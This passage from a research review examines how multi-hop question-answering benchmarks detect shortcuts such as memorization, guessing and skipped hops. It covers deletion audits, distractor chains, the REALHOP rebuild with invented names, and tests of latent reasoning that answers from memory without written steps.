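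Fang and colleagues instead reworded questions without changing their meaning. A model that had memorized the original wording should do worse on the new version. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, but GPT-4o stayed at 72% and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 57%. Some models may have memorized questions, but gains like Phi-4's suggest that rewording also changed the questions' difficulty.

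For MuSiQue, memorizing the individual hops may matter more than memorizing the finished questions. The hops were already public, so a model could have seen "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" and its answer in training without seeing the four-hop question built from it.

Finally, some answers are easy to guess. One 2WikiMultihopQA question asks whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. When Lei and Liu deleted the sentence giving Lang's birthplace, Olmo-3-7B still correctly answered "No". Most pairs of people were born in different places, so "no" is a good guess without the evidence.

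Lei and Liu's results also suggest that small models seldom recall the whole answer. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, they found 743 cases in which a deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of the bridge entity's article title, but the model's answer didn't change. Without any context, the models answered correctly in only 87 of these cases. This result is less informative because some of the unchanged answers were wrong. The models could also still have remembered a single missing fact.

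### Whole articles and longer documents

Tao and colleagues extended the audit to FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. FRAMES links each question to its articles but doesn't divide it into hops, so a model proposed a chain of hops for each question and quoted the evidence for each hop. On 81 selected questions, the three audited models scored 97.5% to 98.8% with all the evidence, averaged over three runs, but their BNR was only 6.6% to 8.1%.

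This is the lowest BNR in the audit but also the hardest to interpret. The models read up to 24,000 characters of each article, far more than a MuSiQue passage. The deletion removed the quoted evidence and some other places where the same names occurred together, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that other routes to the answer may have remained. It may also have been possible to answer without following the proposed hops.

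The models may also have answered some questions from memory, although older models knew few of the answers. In *ReaRAG*, QwQ-32B scored only 14.4% on FRAMES without passages, even by the lenient measure.

For much longer texts, Tao and colleagues used *LongBench v2* (2024), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Its questions have no marked hops, so the team deleted text at random. For each of 100 questions, they made three versions of the context, each missing one continuous fifth of the text.

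If a question depended on one place in the text, each deletion would remove that place with probability 0.2, so a correct answer would survive all three deletions with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. If it depended on two places more than a fifth of the text apart, the probability would fall to 0.6³, or 21.6%. But 75.3% of DeepSeek's correct answers survived all three deletions, as did 81.7% of Gemini's and 75.4% of Qwen's.

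Guessing explains only part of the gap. Each question has four options, and most 2024 models scored between 25% and 30% without the text in tests by the benchmark's creators. If a model guessed at random whenever the important place was missing, it would have an 85% chance of still answering correctly after each deletion and a 61.4% chance of doing so after all three. The rest probably comes from repeated information, clues elsewhere in the text, or current models' prior knowledge of the documents.

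This test measures whether the answer depends on particular parts of a text, so it can't show whether a model skipped a hop. The result also doesn't apply to all long-document benchmarks. On Loong, whose questions span several documents, the same deletions lowered the models' scores by 17 to 22 points, compared with about 2 to 4 on LongBench v2.

### Comparing MuSiQue with the older datasets

All three models had a higher BNR on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA, by about ten points on average. Each model gave at least 240 correct answers on each of the smaller samples, so sampling error should be around two points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference is in the direction MuSiQue was designed to produce.

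But the audit doesn't show that dependency between hops caused the difference. On MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues deleted a whole supporting passage. On the other two datasets, they deleted only the annotated sentences from one article. The rest of the supplied passage could still help a model identify the bridge entity or infer the missing fact, and that alone could produce a lower BNR.

The questions also differ. 2WikiMultihopQA has many comparison questions, which are often easy to guess even with one fact removed. Some MuSiQue questions have three or four hops, which works in the other direction, because a model that does only the last hop gets a lower BNR on longer chains.

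Models also answer fewer of MuSiQue's questions correctly without passages, so they may depend more on its text only because they have memorized fewer of its facts. MuSiQue's filters were partly meant to remove hops that a model could answer from memory, so this greater dependence could still be a benefit of the design, but a different one from preventing skipped hops. A fairer comparison would delete whole passages from all three datasets, match the questions by type and length, and use only hops that the model can't answer from memory.

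## Adding competing chains and invented names

Deleting the evidence for a hop shows whether a model can answer the question without it, but not whether the model skipped the hop or remembered the fact. Changing the evidence can distinguish these two shortcuts. If the context offers a second answer that fits the last hop but fails an earlier one, a model that skips the earlier hop will often choose the wrong answer. If every person and place has an invented name, the model can't fill in a missing fact from memory. Tao and colleagues made both changes to MuSiQue. Their results suggest that dependency between hops does little to block shortcuts when only one answer fits the last hop, but blocks them well when the context also contains competing answers.

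### Contradicting documents for HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal tried an early version of this in 2019, with a procedure called AddDoc. One HotpotQA question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for that word. AddDoc removes this shortcut in four steps:

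1. Copy the supporting document that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi", or with another answer from the dataset if no similar word is available.
3. Replace the document's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title. "Tata Consultancy Services" becomes "Valencia Street Circuit".
4. Put the altered copy into the context in place of a distractor.

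Without the third step, the copy would say that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Delhi, and the question would have two defensible answers. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples by hand and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

Their main test added four altered copies for each supporting document that contained the answer. They compared HotpotQA's baseline with a two-step model, which focuses on different words of the question at each step and learns to find the bridge entity. They also trained a version of each to identify the supporting sentences. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

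| Model | Ordinary training, original context | Ordinary training, altered copies added | Trained with altered copies, original context | Trained with altered copies, altered copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, identifies support | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, identifies support | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

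With ordinary training, the baseline lost 16 points. When an altered copy turned a correct answer into a wrong one, 96.3% of the wrong answers included text from an altered copy. This is good evidence that the baseline had been matching words, because a model that had identified Sachin Warrier's employer would be unlikely to choose the fake company, which has no connection to him.

Training with altered copies nearly closed the gap for the two models that identify supporting sentences. These models may have learned to connect the documents, or only to recognize the copies. A randomly chosen title would have appeared nowhere else in the context, which could have exposed a copy, so Jiang and Bansal added a real document with the same title. But the copies could still contain odd details, such as an IT company named after a racing circuit, and a language model later easily detected the changed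 names in *ChainCheck*.

AddDoc also can't fix a question that one document answers completely. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence names the film, the director and the producers. Any altered copy that supplied a rival answer would have to contradict that sentence.

### Complete wrong chains

AddDoc does not lower large language models' scores. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler ran it on 2,000 questions. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7 F1, Llama-2-70B from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0. The models may still have used shortcuts, since Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1 when the researchers removed the bridging paragraph, as in the disconnected reasoning probe, against 68.7 on ordinary questions. AddDoc's copies are probably too easy to dismiss, because nothing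 else in the context leads to them.

A better distractor would connect to the question. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) mapped the chain of entities from question to answer and based their attack on it. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that this method adds only one distracting sentence, so they add a complete wrong chain instead.

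They start from a question that people have split into two hops, then change one detail. For example, one question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Changing "home" to "playoff" slightly changes the first hop. GPT-4 then writes two paragraphs, one placing the team's playoff games at the invented Maple Leaf Arena and another giving that arena 4,500 seats. These paragraphs replace two distractors. A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow this chain to the wrong answer.

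The researchers inspected 232 examples and discarded 13 whose new paragraphs contradicted the real ones. They then tested four large language models and a Longformer trained on HotpotQA. The last two columns compare complete wrong chains with paragraphs that answer only the second hop:

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with distractors | Drop from complete wrong chains | Drop from second-hop paragraphs only |
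|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 16.1 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.7 |

Adding more competing chains lowered scores further. With four fake paragraphs instead of two, GPT-3.5's score fell from 78.5 to 43.1. GPT-4 was less affected in a separate test on 250 questions, losing 7 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four.

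Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that large language models get around multi-hop reasoning, but more subtly than older models. Their last two columns suggest a different explanation. A model that does only the last hop should do worse with second-hop paragraphs than with complete wrong chains, because every second-hop paragraph contains a rival answer, but only half the paragraphs in a wrong chain do. Longformer does, but all four large language models do worse with complete wrong chains. They were apparently using the first hop, since a wrong first hop made the rival answer more convincing, but they overlooked the detail that should have ruled that answer out. That is a mistake in performing a hop rather than a failure to perform it. The comparison is only approximate because the columns use different sets of questions.

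### Lower accuracy and dependence on evidence

A drop in accuracy could therefore have several causes. The model may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, or it may have attempted every hop and confused home games with playoff games. Some of the new questions may also be ambiguous. A hockey team can play some playoff games at home, so a careful reader might hesitate over the Maple Leaf Arena, even though another passage states where the team played its home games.

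The reverse inference fails too, because a model can keep its accuracy and still not need every hop. Tao and colleagues tested this by running their deletion audit on two datasets with added wrong chains. One was a set of 300 HotpotQA questions with Bhuiya and colleagues' distractors. The other was 300 MuSiQue questions from FalseCoTQA (2025), which adds false chains grounded in background knowledge. The false chains stayed in place when Tao and colleagues deleted a supporting passage. Averaged over the same three models as before, the results were:

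| Dataset | Accuracy with all evidence (%) | BNR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 16.6 |
| HotpotQA with plausible distractors | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA, from MuSiQue | 63.8 | 43.5 |

BNR, the share of hops whose removal makes a model fail, rose on both datasets, but accuracy does not show this. On HotpotQA, the distractors that lowered GPT-3.5's score by 24 points apparently do not lower the scores of 2026 models, yet BNR is almost three times as high with them. Accuracy is 24 points lower on FalseCoTQA than on MuSiQue, but BNR is lower on FalseCoTQA than with the plausible distractors. Ranking FalseCoTQA and the distractors by difficulty would therefore wrongly favor FalseCoTQA as a test of whether models need each hop.

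These comparisons are rough because each row uses different questions. The deletions also differ. For ordinary HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the supporting sentences. FalseCoTQA also has a noisier baseline, since deleting an irrelevant passage lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 63.0% to 55.8%.

About half of the deletions left the correct answer unchanged even with a wrong chain in the context. In the hockey question, for example, the passage about the real arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, places it in Lewiston, Maine. A model can therefore choose the right arena by matching the town's name, even without the passage that says where the Lewiston Maineiacs played at home. It may also recall from training where the team played. The wrong chain tests whether the model detects one word, but it blocks neither of these shortcuts.

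A BNR of 48.9% is also close to the 50% expected from a model that always skips the first of two hops, but a model that performs both hops and can recall half of the missing facts would score the same. To distinguish these two models, a test also has to make recall impossible.

### Invented names, split facts and a rival for every hop

REALHOP, Tao and colleagues' method for rebuilding questions, does this by combining three changes. Their example is a chain that runs from a man to his son, then to a manuscript the son wrote, and then to the museum that displays it.

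The first change replaces the names in the question, the supporting facts and the answer. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. No model can have learned in training where *Winter Letters* is on display. The dependency graph stays the same because the relations do not change.

Next, REALHOP splits some facts into joint premises, statements that give the fact only when combined. For example, to convey that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*, the text lists the manuscript under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue and then names Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The plan for each question must split at least half of its hops this way, including the last. Splitting a fact adds work inside a hop, but Tao and colleagues don't count it as an extra hop.

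The third change adds a competing chain for every hop, which breaks one required relation and leads to a wrong answer. For example, Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A model that looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and must use the fact that the question is about the son to choose between them. For the authorship hop, the son might have translated another manuscript, which a third museum displays.

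REALHOP uses two kinds of competing chain. A strict chain breaks only the relation at the hop it targets, and every later relation matches the question. At least one complete strict chain per hop must survive the checks. A flexible chain can break a later relation instead, and it can lose some links if the checks remove unsafe facts.

Language models write the new sentences and insert them into existing passages, leaving the original text in place. The correct facts go into the passages that held the original evidence. Automated checks detect missing facts and altered text, and a semantic review covers ambiguous names and accidental second answers. Unlike MuSiQue's filter, these checks don't select questions based on whether a model fails when evidence is missing. The deletion tests come afterwards, so a high BNR isn't simply the result of keeping questions that scored well on those tests.

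The rebuilt set contains 790 questions, each paired with its MuSiQue original. Mean BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with all the evidence fell from 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%. Most questions therefore remained answerable, and each model's BNR is based on hundreds of correct answers.

Two checks make it unlikely that the increase is an artifact. First, among questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they were rebuilt, BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points. Second, when irrelevant text was deleted from the rebuilt questions, 90% to 93% of correct answers stayed correct, compared with about 6% when a supporting passage was missing. About 97% stayed correct when irrelevant text was deleted from the original questions, so the rebuilt ones are somewhat more sensitive to deletion, but this explains only a small part of the increase.

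The method also worked on FRAMES, whose questions draw on whole Wikipedia articles. On the same 81 questions as in the audit, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to 88.9–89.9%. Since the original questions had the lowest BNR of any dataset in the audit, this suggests the method doesn't depend on MuSiQue's particular questions.

### What dependency does without competition

REALHOP changes several things at once, so the overall increase doesn't show which of them mattered. Tao and colleagues therefore added the changes in stages to 73 MuSiQue questions, 39 with two hops, 23 with three and 11 with four. They measured BNR on the three current models, and accuracy on those and on six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

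| Version of the questions | BNR, current models (%) | Accuracy, current models (%) | Accuracy, earlier models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| Rewritten correct chain only | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| With flexible competing chains | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| With strict competing chains | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| With both | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

Rewriting the correct chain raised BNR by 35 points, while current models' accuracy hardly changed. Invented names probably account for much of the increase, because models can no longer recall missing facts. Splitting facts into joint premises may also have contributed. The experiment has no version with new names and unsplit facts, so it can't separate the two effects.

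The second row is the most informative about dependency. Each hop still depends on the one before, and a model can't recall invented facts from memory. Yet 42% of deletions left the correct answer intact, averaged over questions in the same way as BNR.

The answer is a newly coined name that the model can't get from memory or from the original text, so deleting the last hop's passage should almost always make the model fail. With this mix of lengths, the last hop makes up 41% of the average question's hops and the earlier hops 59%. If every last-hop deletion caused a failure, then the 42% of deletions after which models still answered correctly were all deletions of earlier hops, which means models still answered correctly after about 71% of earlier-hop deletions (0.42 / 0.59).

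Without the passage about Evan Hale's son, for example, a model can still find the only manuscript that any museum displays. This is the Vonnegut shortcut again, but memory can't explain it here. The same calculation for the other rows gives about 25% with flexible competing chains, 22% with strict ones and 15% with both. All four versions have the same dependency graph, but they differ in whether another answer in the context fits the remaining hops.

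This supports a narrower version of Trivedi and colleagues' argument. Making a hop's wording depend on an earlier answer helps only if the context contains something else the incomplete wording could refer to. MuSiQue tries to ensure this by testing each masked hop with a model, but its distractors come from a search and may not include a close alternative, whereas REALHOP writes one directly.

### How well current models follow the chain

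If a model still answers correctly after a deletion, a shortcut was available, but the model may not use it when nothing is missing. Adding competing chains gives better evidence about normal behavior, because a model that skips hops should then often answer incorrectly even with the complete input.

A model that performs only the last hop has to guess among all the answers that fit it. In a two-hop question, at least one strict competing chain breaks the first relation but matches the last, so the model has at least two candidates and guesses correctly at most 50% of the time. A question with k hops has at least k candidates if the competing chains all end in different answers, so the success rate is at most 1/k, which averages about 41% over the 73 questions.

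The current models scored 87.9% with strict competing chains, more than twice that. Their high accuracy and high BNR together suggest that they use the earlier hops to choose between the answers. Another possible cue is the text around the correct facts, which sit in the passages that held the original evidence and might look more relevant as a result. But that cue would still be there after an earlier hop was deleted, and the models usually failed then. The low BNR on ordinary MuSiQue appears to be due more to questions that can be answered without the earlier hops than to the models being unable to use them.

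The earlier models did much worse. GPT-4o answered 68.5% of the rewritten questions correctly without competing chains, 24.7% with strict ones and 16.4% with both. It could handle most of the invented names and split facts, so the competing chains must have caused most of the decline. The score of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, also fell from 72.6% to 37.0%. On larger samples of 305 to 353 questions, the six models' average fell from 57.9% on the originals to 18.2% on the fully rebuilt versions.

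These scores don't prove that GPT-4o had been skipping hops, because 24.7% is well below the 41% that random guessing among the minimum number of candidates would allow. There may have been more candidates than the minimum, or GPT-4o may have tended to follow the wrong chains. For example, if a question asks about a son who wrote a displayed manuscript, a model that checks relations loosely can follow the full chain for a nephew who wrote one instead. Nobody measured BNR for the earlier models, because they answered too few of the rebuilt questions correctly.

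Current models make similar mistakes less often. On the full set of 790 questions, 64% to 70% of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned competing chain. Their remaining errors therefore come largely from confusing similar relations, rather than from failing to find the passages or giving the wrong type of answer.

### Limits of the ablation

Seventy-three questions are enough to establish the larger effects. The sampling error for one model would be only about six points even if every question's BNR were either 0 or 100%. That is well below the 35-point gain from rewriting and the further 27 or 29 points from adding one kind of competing chain. But the difference between flexible and strict chains is less than two points and could easily be due to chance, as could part of the final gain from combining them.

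The selection of questions matters less, though it did affect accuracy. Tao and colleagues excluded seven faulty questions from their sample of 80, all of which at most two of nine models had answered correctly. One asked which county borders Bancroft's county, but several do. Removing such questions helps the comparison, but it also makes current models' 94.9% on the originals higher than their score on MuSiQue as a whole.

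The original text that remains in the passages is a more serious complication. In the version with only the rewritten chain, the question asks about invented people, while nearly everything else in the context is about real ones. A model can therefore find the end of the chain by looking for the few sentences with invented names. MuSiQue's ordinary distractors may also distract the model less once the names no longer match their subject matter. Both effects would make hops easier to skip than in an ordinary dataset. The 71% estimate applies to this artificial version, and the rate for real documents without close rivals could be lower.

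Invented names can also carry clues. In one of Tao and colleagues' example sentences, Evan Hale's son is called Liam Hale. If the family relationship were stated in a separate passage and that passage were missing, a model could guess the relationship from the shared surname. It would then be inferring the missing hop rather than ignoring it.

Removing a passage with correct evidence can also break a competing chain, because some of that chain's sentences may be in the same passage. With fewer competing chains left, guessing becomes easier and BNR is lower than it would otherwise be. Because the main audit removes whole passages, it also doesn't test whether a model needs both of the joint premises. A planned split can fail to make either premise necessary, and the automatic checks give a warning for this but don't reject the question.

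### Longer documents

Tao and colleagues also wrote 216 questions for documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, using LongBench v2 as the source. Sixteen models had scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the corresponding original questions, a spread of 13.9 points. On the new questions, in the same multiple-choice format, scores ranged from 35.2% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 94.4% for Claude Opus 5, a spread of 59.2 points. Without answer options, scores averaged over three trials ranged from 26.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.

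The wider spread makes the new questions more useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the originals measured the wrong thing. The new questions come from invented chains and use the originals only as a guide to style, so this isn't a before-and-after test like the one on MuSiQue. BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1% for three models, but those models answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, so each figure rests on about 60 to 90 questions.

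In a more direct comparison, deleting a random fifth of the text lowered the three models' accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points on the original questions and by 11.4 to 23.8 points on the new ones. The larger drop would be expected if the new questions need evidence from several separate places.

### Other counterfactual datasets

Several other datasets use invented or altered facts, but they don't all remove the influence of memory. If a passage changes a fact about a real person, it may contradict what a model learned in training. For example, the passage might say that Maria Theresa died in Prague, when the model has learned that she died in Vienna. A passage about an invented person avoids this problem because the model has learned nothing about that person.

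*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025) tests how models combine stored knowledge with new premises that reinforce it, add to it, contradict it or are unrelated to it. One of the two main failures it identifies in GPT-4o and other models is ignoring the context and relying on stored facts. A model can therefore fail a counterfactual question because it uses stored facts instead of the passage, even if it performs every hop. Invented entities avoid this problem, which gives REALHOP's renaming an advantage over changing facts about real people.

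Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Inherent Multi-hop Reasoning Ability*, compare counterfactual passages with a factual control group and score the steps that lead to each answer. A two-hop question has eight possible patterns, since each hop and the final answer can be right or wrong. They found that models often reached the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, which inflated their scores. On their dataset, *CofCA*, GPT-4 scored 62.8 F1, against 82.3 on datasets built from Wikipedia. Familiar facts probably explain part of the 19.5-point gap, but the questions also differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much GPT-4 relied on memory.

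*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) is closer to REALHOP. It puts counterfactual entities into factual chains and adds wrong chains that diverge at different hops, so a model that performs the first hop correctly can still go wrong at the second or third. Yun, Kwon and Kim report that large language models do substantially worse on it than on standard datasets. As with FalseCoTQA, this shows that the questions are harder, but not whether correct answers depend on every hop. Deleting one hop's evidence at a time would test that, and would also help show whether REALHOP's high BNR comes from the general idea or from its particular way of writing the passages.

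ShatterMed-QA (2026), a medical dataset, addresses a different kind of shortcut by removing over-connected concepts from a knowledge graph. Inflammation, for example, is related to so many diseases and drugs that it could link a symptom to a treatment without going through the intended diagnosis. Competing chains wouldn't block this shortcut, because it leads to the correct answer.

### The cost in naturalness

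HotpotQA's questions sound like ones a person might ask about real articles. REALHOP's context, by contrast, might describe a real museum and then mention that entry E7 of a catalogue lists an invented museum as a venue. Few ordinary documents are written like this. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic names and planned chains don't cover the full range of questions people have.

The strange text could lower scores for reasons unrelated to multi-hop reasoning. For the rewritten chain, the ablation limits how large this effect could be, since changing the names and facts lowered scores by only about two points for current models and about seven for earlier ones. But every competing chain also adds sentences, so the ablation can't separate the difficulty of choosing between similar chains from any confusion caused by the extra text. A control that adds the same number of invented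 sentences, about subjects that don't compete with the answer, would help.

The rebuilt MuSiQue questions seem mostly sound. Two annotators checked 100 of them, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. In the other two, inserting a new sentence into an old passage made a pronoun refer to the wrong person. The annotators saw the correct answer and the relevant sentences, so it is unknown how well people would answer the questions given the full context.

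Bhuiya and colleagues asked people to answer questions with their distractors. Five participants each answered 49 questions and were right 70.6% of the time on average. Combining their votes, with half credit for some split results, gave 84.6%. Some participants found the questions "a bit tricky". The researchers overstate these results when they call them strong evidence that the distractors don't affect people. Participants saw only the relevant lines and chose from four or five options, and no group answered the same questions without the misleading lines.

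Whether the loss of naturalness matters depends on how the score is used. Near matches do occur in real work. For example, a company's files may contain two contracts with similar names, one signed by the parent company and the other by a subsidiary, and a system that confuses them will give a wrong answer with apparently good evidence. REALHOP is a reasonable test of whether a system can tell such documents apart. But it includes at least one near match for every hop, and nobody has measured how often near matches occur in real documents. A model's accuracy on REALHOP is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary questions, which may have only one plausible answer.

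## Answering from memory without written steps

In the memory-only setting, a model has to recall the fact for every hop. The strictest tests also forbid writing any intermediate steps, so the model has to combine the facts internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. The main shortcut is to associate something in the question directly with the answer, such as Scarlett Johansson with the United States. Researchers can't tell from a correct answer whether the model combined the facts or used such an association, so they have to choose questions or training data that make the association unlikely. Scores fell sharply when they first did this in 2024. By 2026, though, the best models could combine two or three remembered facts in ways that association doesn't easily explain.

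### The compositionality gap

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Models can write out that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but they often fail when they must name her immediately.

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can answer both single hops. If a model knows both facts for 50 questions and correctly answers 30 of the two-hop versions, the gap is 40%. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, note that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

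The measure counts every correct answer as a successful combination of facts. But "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in text, so a model may connect them without using John Lennon. The gap can therefore look smaller than it is.

### Filtering out associations

SOCRATES, a dataset that Yang, Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove these easy successes. The first filter drops a question if its first entity and its answer occur in the same document, since a model could have learned to link them there. The second drops questions whose answers a model can guess. For example, "the United States" is a good guess for the host of an unnamed Olympics, whoever the question is about.

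The researchers then take the remaining questions for which a model knows both single facts and measure the share it answers correctly without writing any steps. This share, called latent composability, is the complement of the compositionality gap, measured on cleaner questions.

Of the questions that Press and colleagues had used, 85% were open to shortcuts, and tests without the filters gave scores about three times as high. The threefold difference is better evidence that models had benefited from the associations, because the 85% describes only the questions, not how models answered them.

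The results also depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o correctly combined the facts in 84.5% of questions linked by a country, but in only 5.7% of those linked by a year. One possible reason is that people write about countries as subjects in their own right, but more often mention years as details of something else. A model may therefore get much more practice recalling facts about a country than recalling what happened in a given year.

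No filter can fully exclude shortcuts in a commercial model, because the model's training text is secret and a search of other text can miss a document that links the two entities. Balesni and colleagues think filtering at this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorization.

### Chains that pass through numbers

Another approach is to write questions whose first entity and answer have no reason to occur together. Numbers make this easy, as in the following chain:

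1. What is the atomic number of silver? 47.
2. Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus that number? André Gide, in 1947.
3. On what day of the month was he born? The 22nd.
4. Which US state was the 22nd to join the Union? Alabama.

A question can stop after the second, third or fourth hop. Silver has no particular connection with Gide, and even less with Alabama. In a January 2026 dataset of such questions, each template also has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

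Models had to answer immediately, but some prompts listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gives the model more tokens to process before it replies, but no information about the answer.

| Model | Two hops, no filler (%) | Two hops, filler (%) | Three hops, no filler (%) | Three hops, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

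The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Newer models didn't always do better, as Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Claude Opus 4. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

Missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the complete questions when it could reason in writing. It could also follow a chain when the prompt included a table of possible facts for each hop. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop ones. The difficulty therefore seems to be recalling a fact about an entity that isn't named in the prompt.

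Answering without written steps is harder when one hop depends on another. Models did better when they had to recall several separate facts and add the results, such as the atomic number of silver and the age at which a composer died. Each of those lookups can start from a name in the question, but a model has to recall silver's atomic number, 47, before it can look up Gide as the winner of the 1947 Nobel Prize in Literature.

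The rise from 46% to 60% with filler suggests that Gemini 3 Pro was still computing something after it had read the question. If it had only stored a link between silver and Gide, 300 irrelevant numbers shouldn't have helped it much. Filler might also help it retrieve a weakly stored link, though, so this isn't conclusive.

The sudden failure at four hops is harder to interpret. Adding a third hop reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 60% to 34%, a ratio of 0.57. If the fourth hop had reduced the score by the same ratio, it would have been about 19%. The actual score was lower, which could be because the model can do only a fixed amount of internal processing or because of the particular facts used in the four-hop questions.

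There are also doubts about Gemini 3 Pro's scores, because users can't switch off its reasoning. To limit this, the test began the model's reply for it and marked any response returned with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service returning that text, but its near-chance score on four hops makes this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have helped it do well there too. The questions also came from a limited set of templates, and scores depended on which facts the questions used. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

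### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a later 2026 model, can apparently go further. One handwritten question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with a longer and longer description of the city. The table counts each lookup as a hop and compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, over 20 or 50 attempts per question:

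| How the question identifies the city | Hops | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

All four questions have the same answer, but Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city got longer. This suggests that Astra was using the description. If it had been recognizing the style of the question and producing a memorized element, the longer description should have made little difference.

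The last hop is fairly easy to guess. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements, so a random choice among them would be right about 14% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that it can do six hops, but its scores on the other three versions are far above 14%. All these scores come from repeated attempts at variants of a single question, so they are little evidence of how often Astra would succeed on others.

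Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt and measures how well models do on 43 benchmarks when they can't write out any reasoning. On one task, N-hop lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even with ten hops. A lookup task presumably tests following links more than remembering facts, so this result doesn't mean that Astra can recall ten facts in a row.

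Astra's design may be part of the reason. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays a report by The Information that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. In an ordinary transformer, information moves through the layers only once for each token. If the model identifies the bridge entity in a late layer, the earlier layers that may hold the next fact have already run. A loop runs them again, so the model can still use them. Astra differs from earlier OpenAI models in other ways, so we can't tell from its scores how much the loop contributes.

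### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers can teach a model facts about invented people, which its original training text can't have linked. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in each chain in separate training documents. For 450 of the chains, they also trained models on the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

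Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. They could combine these facts to answer new questions when they wrote out the steps, but performed at chance when they didn't.

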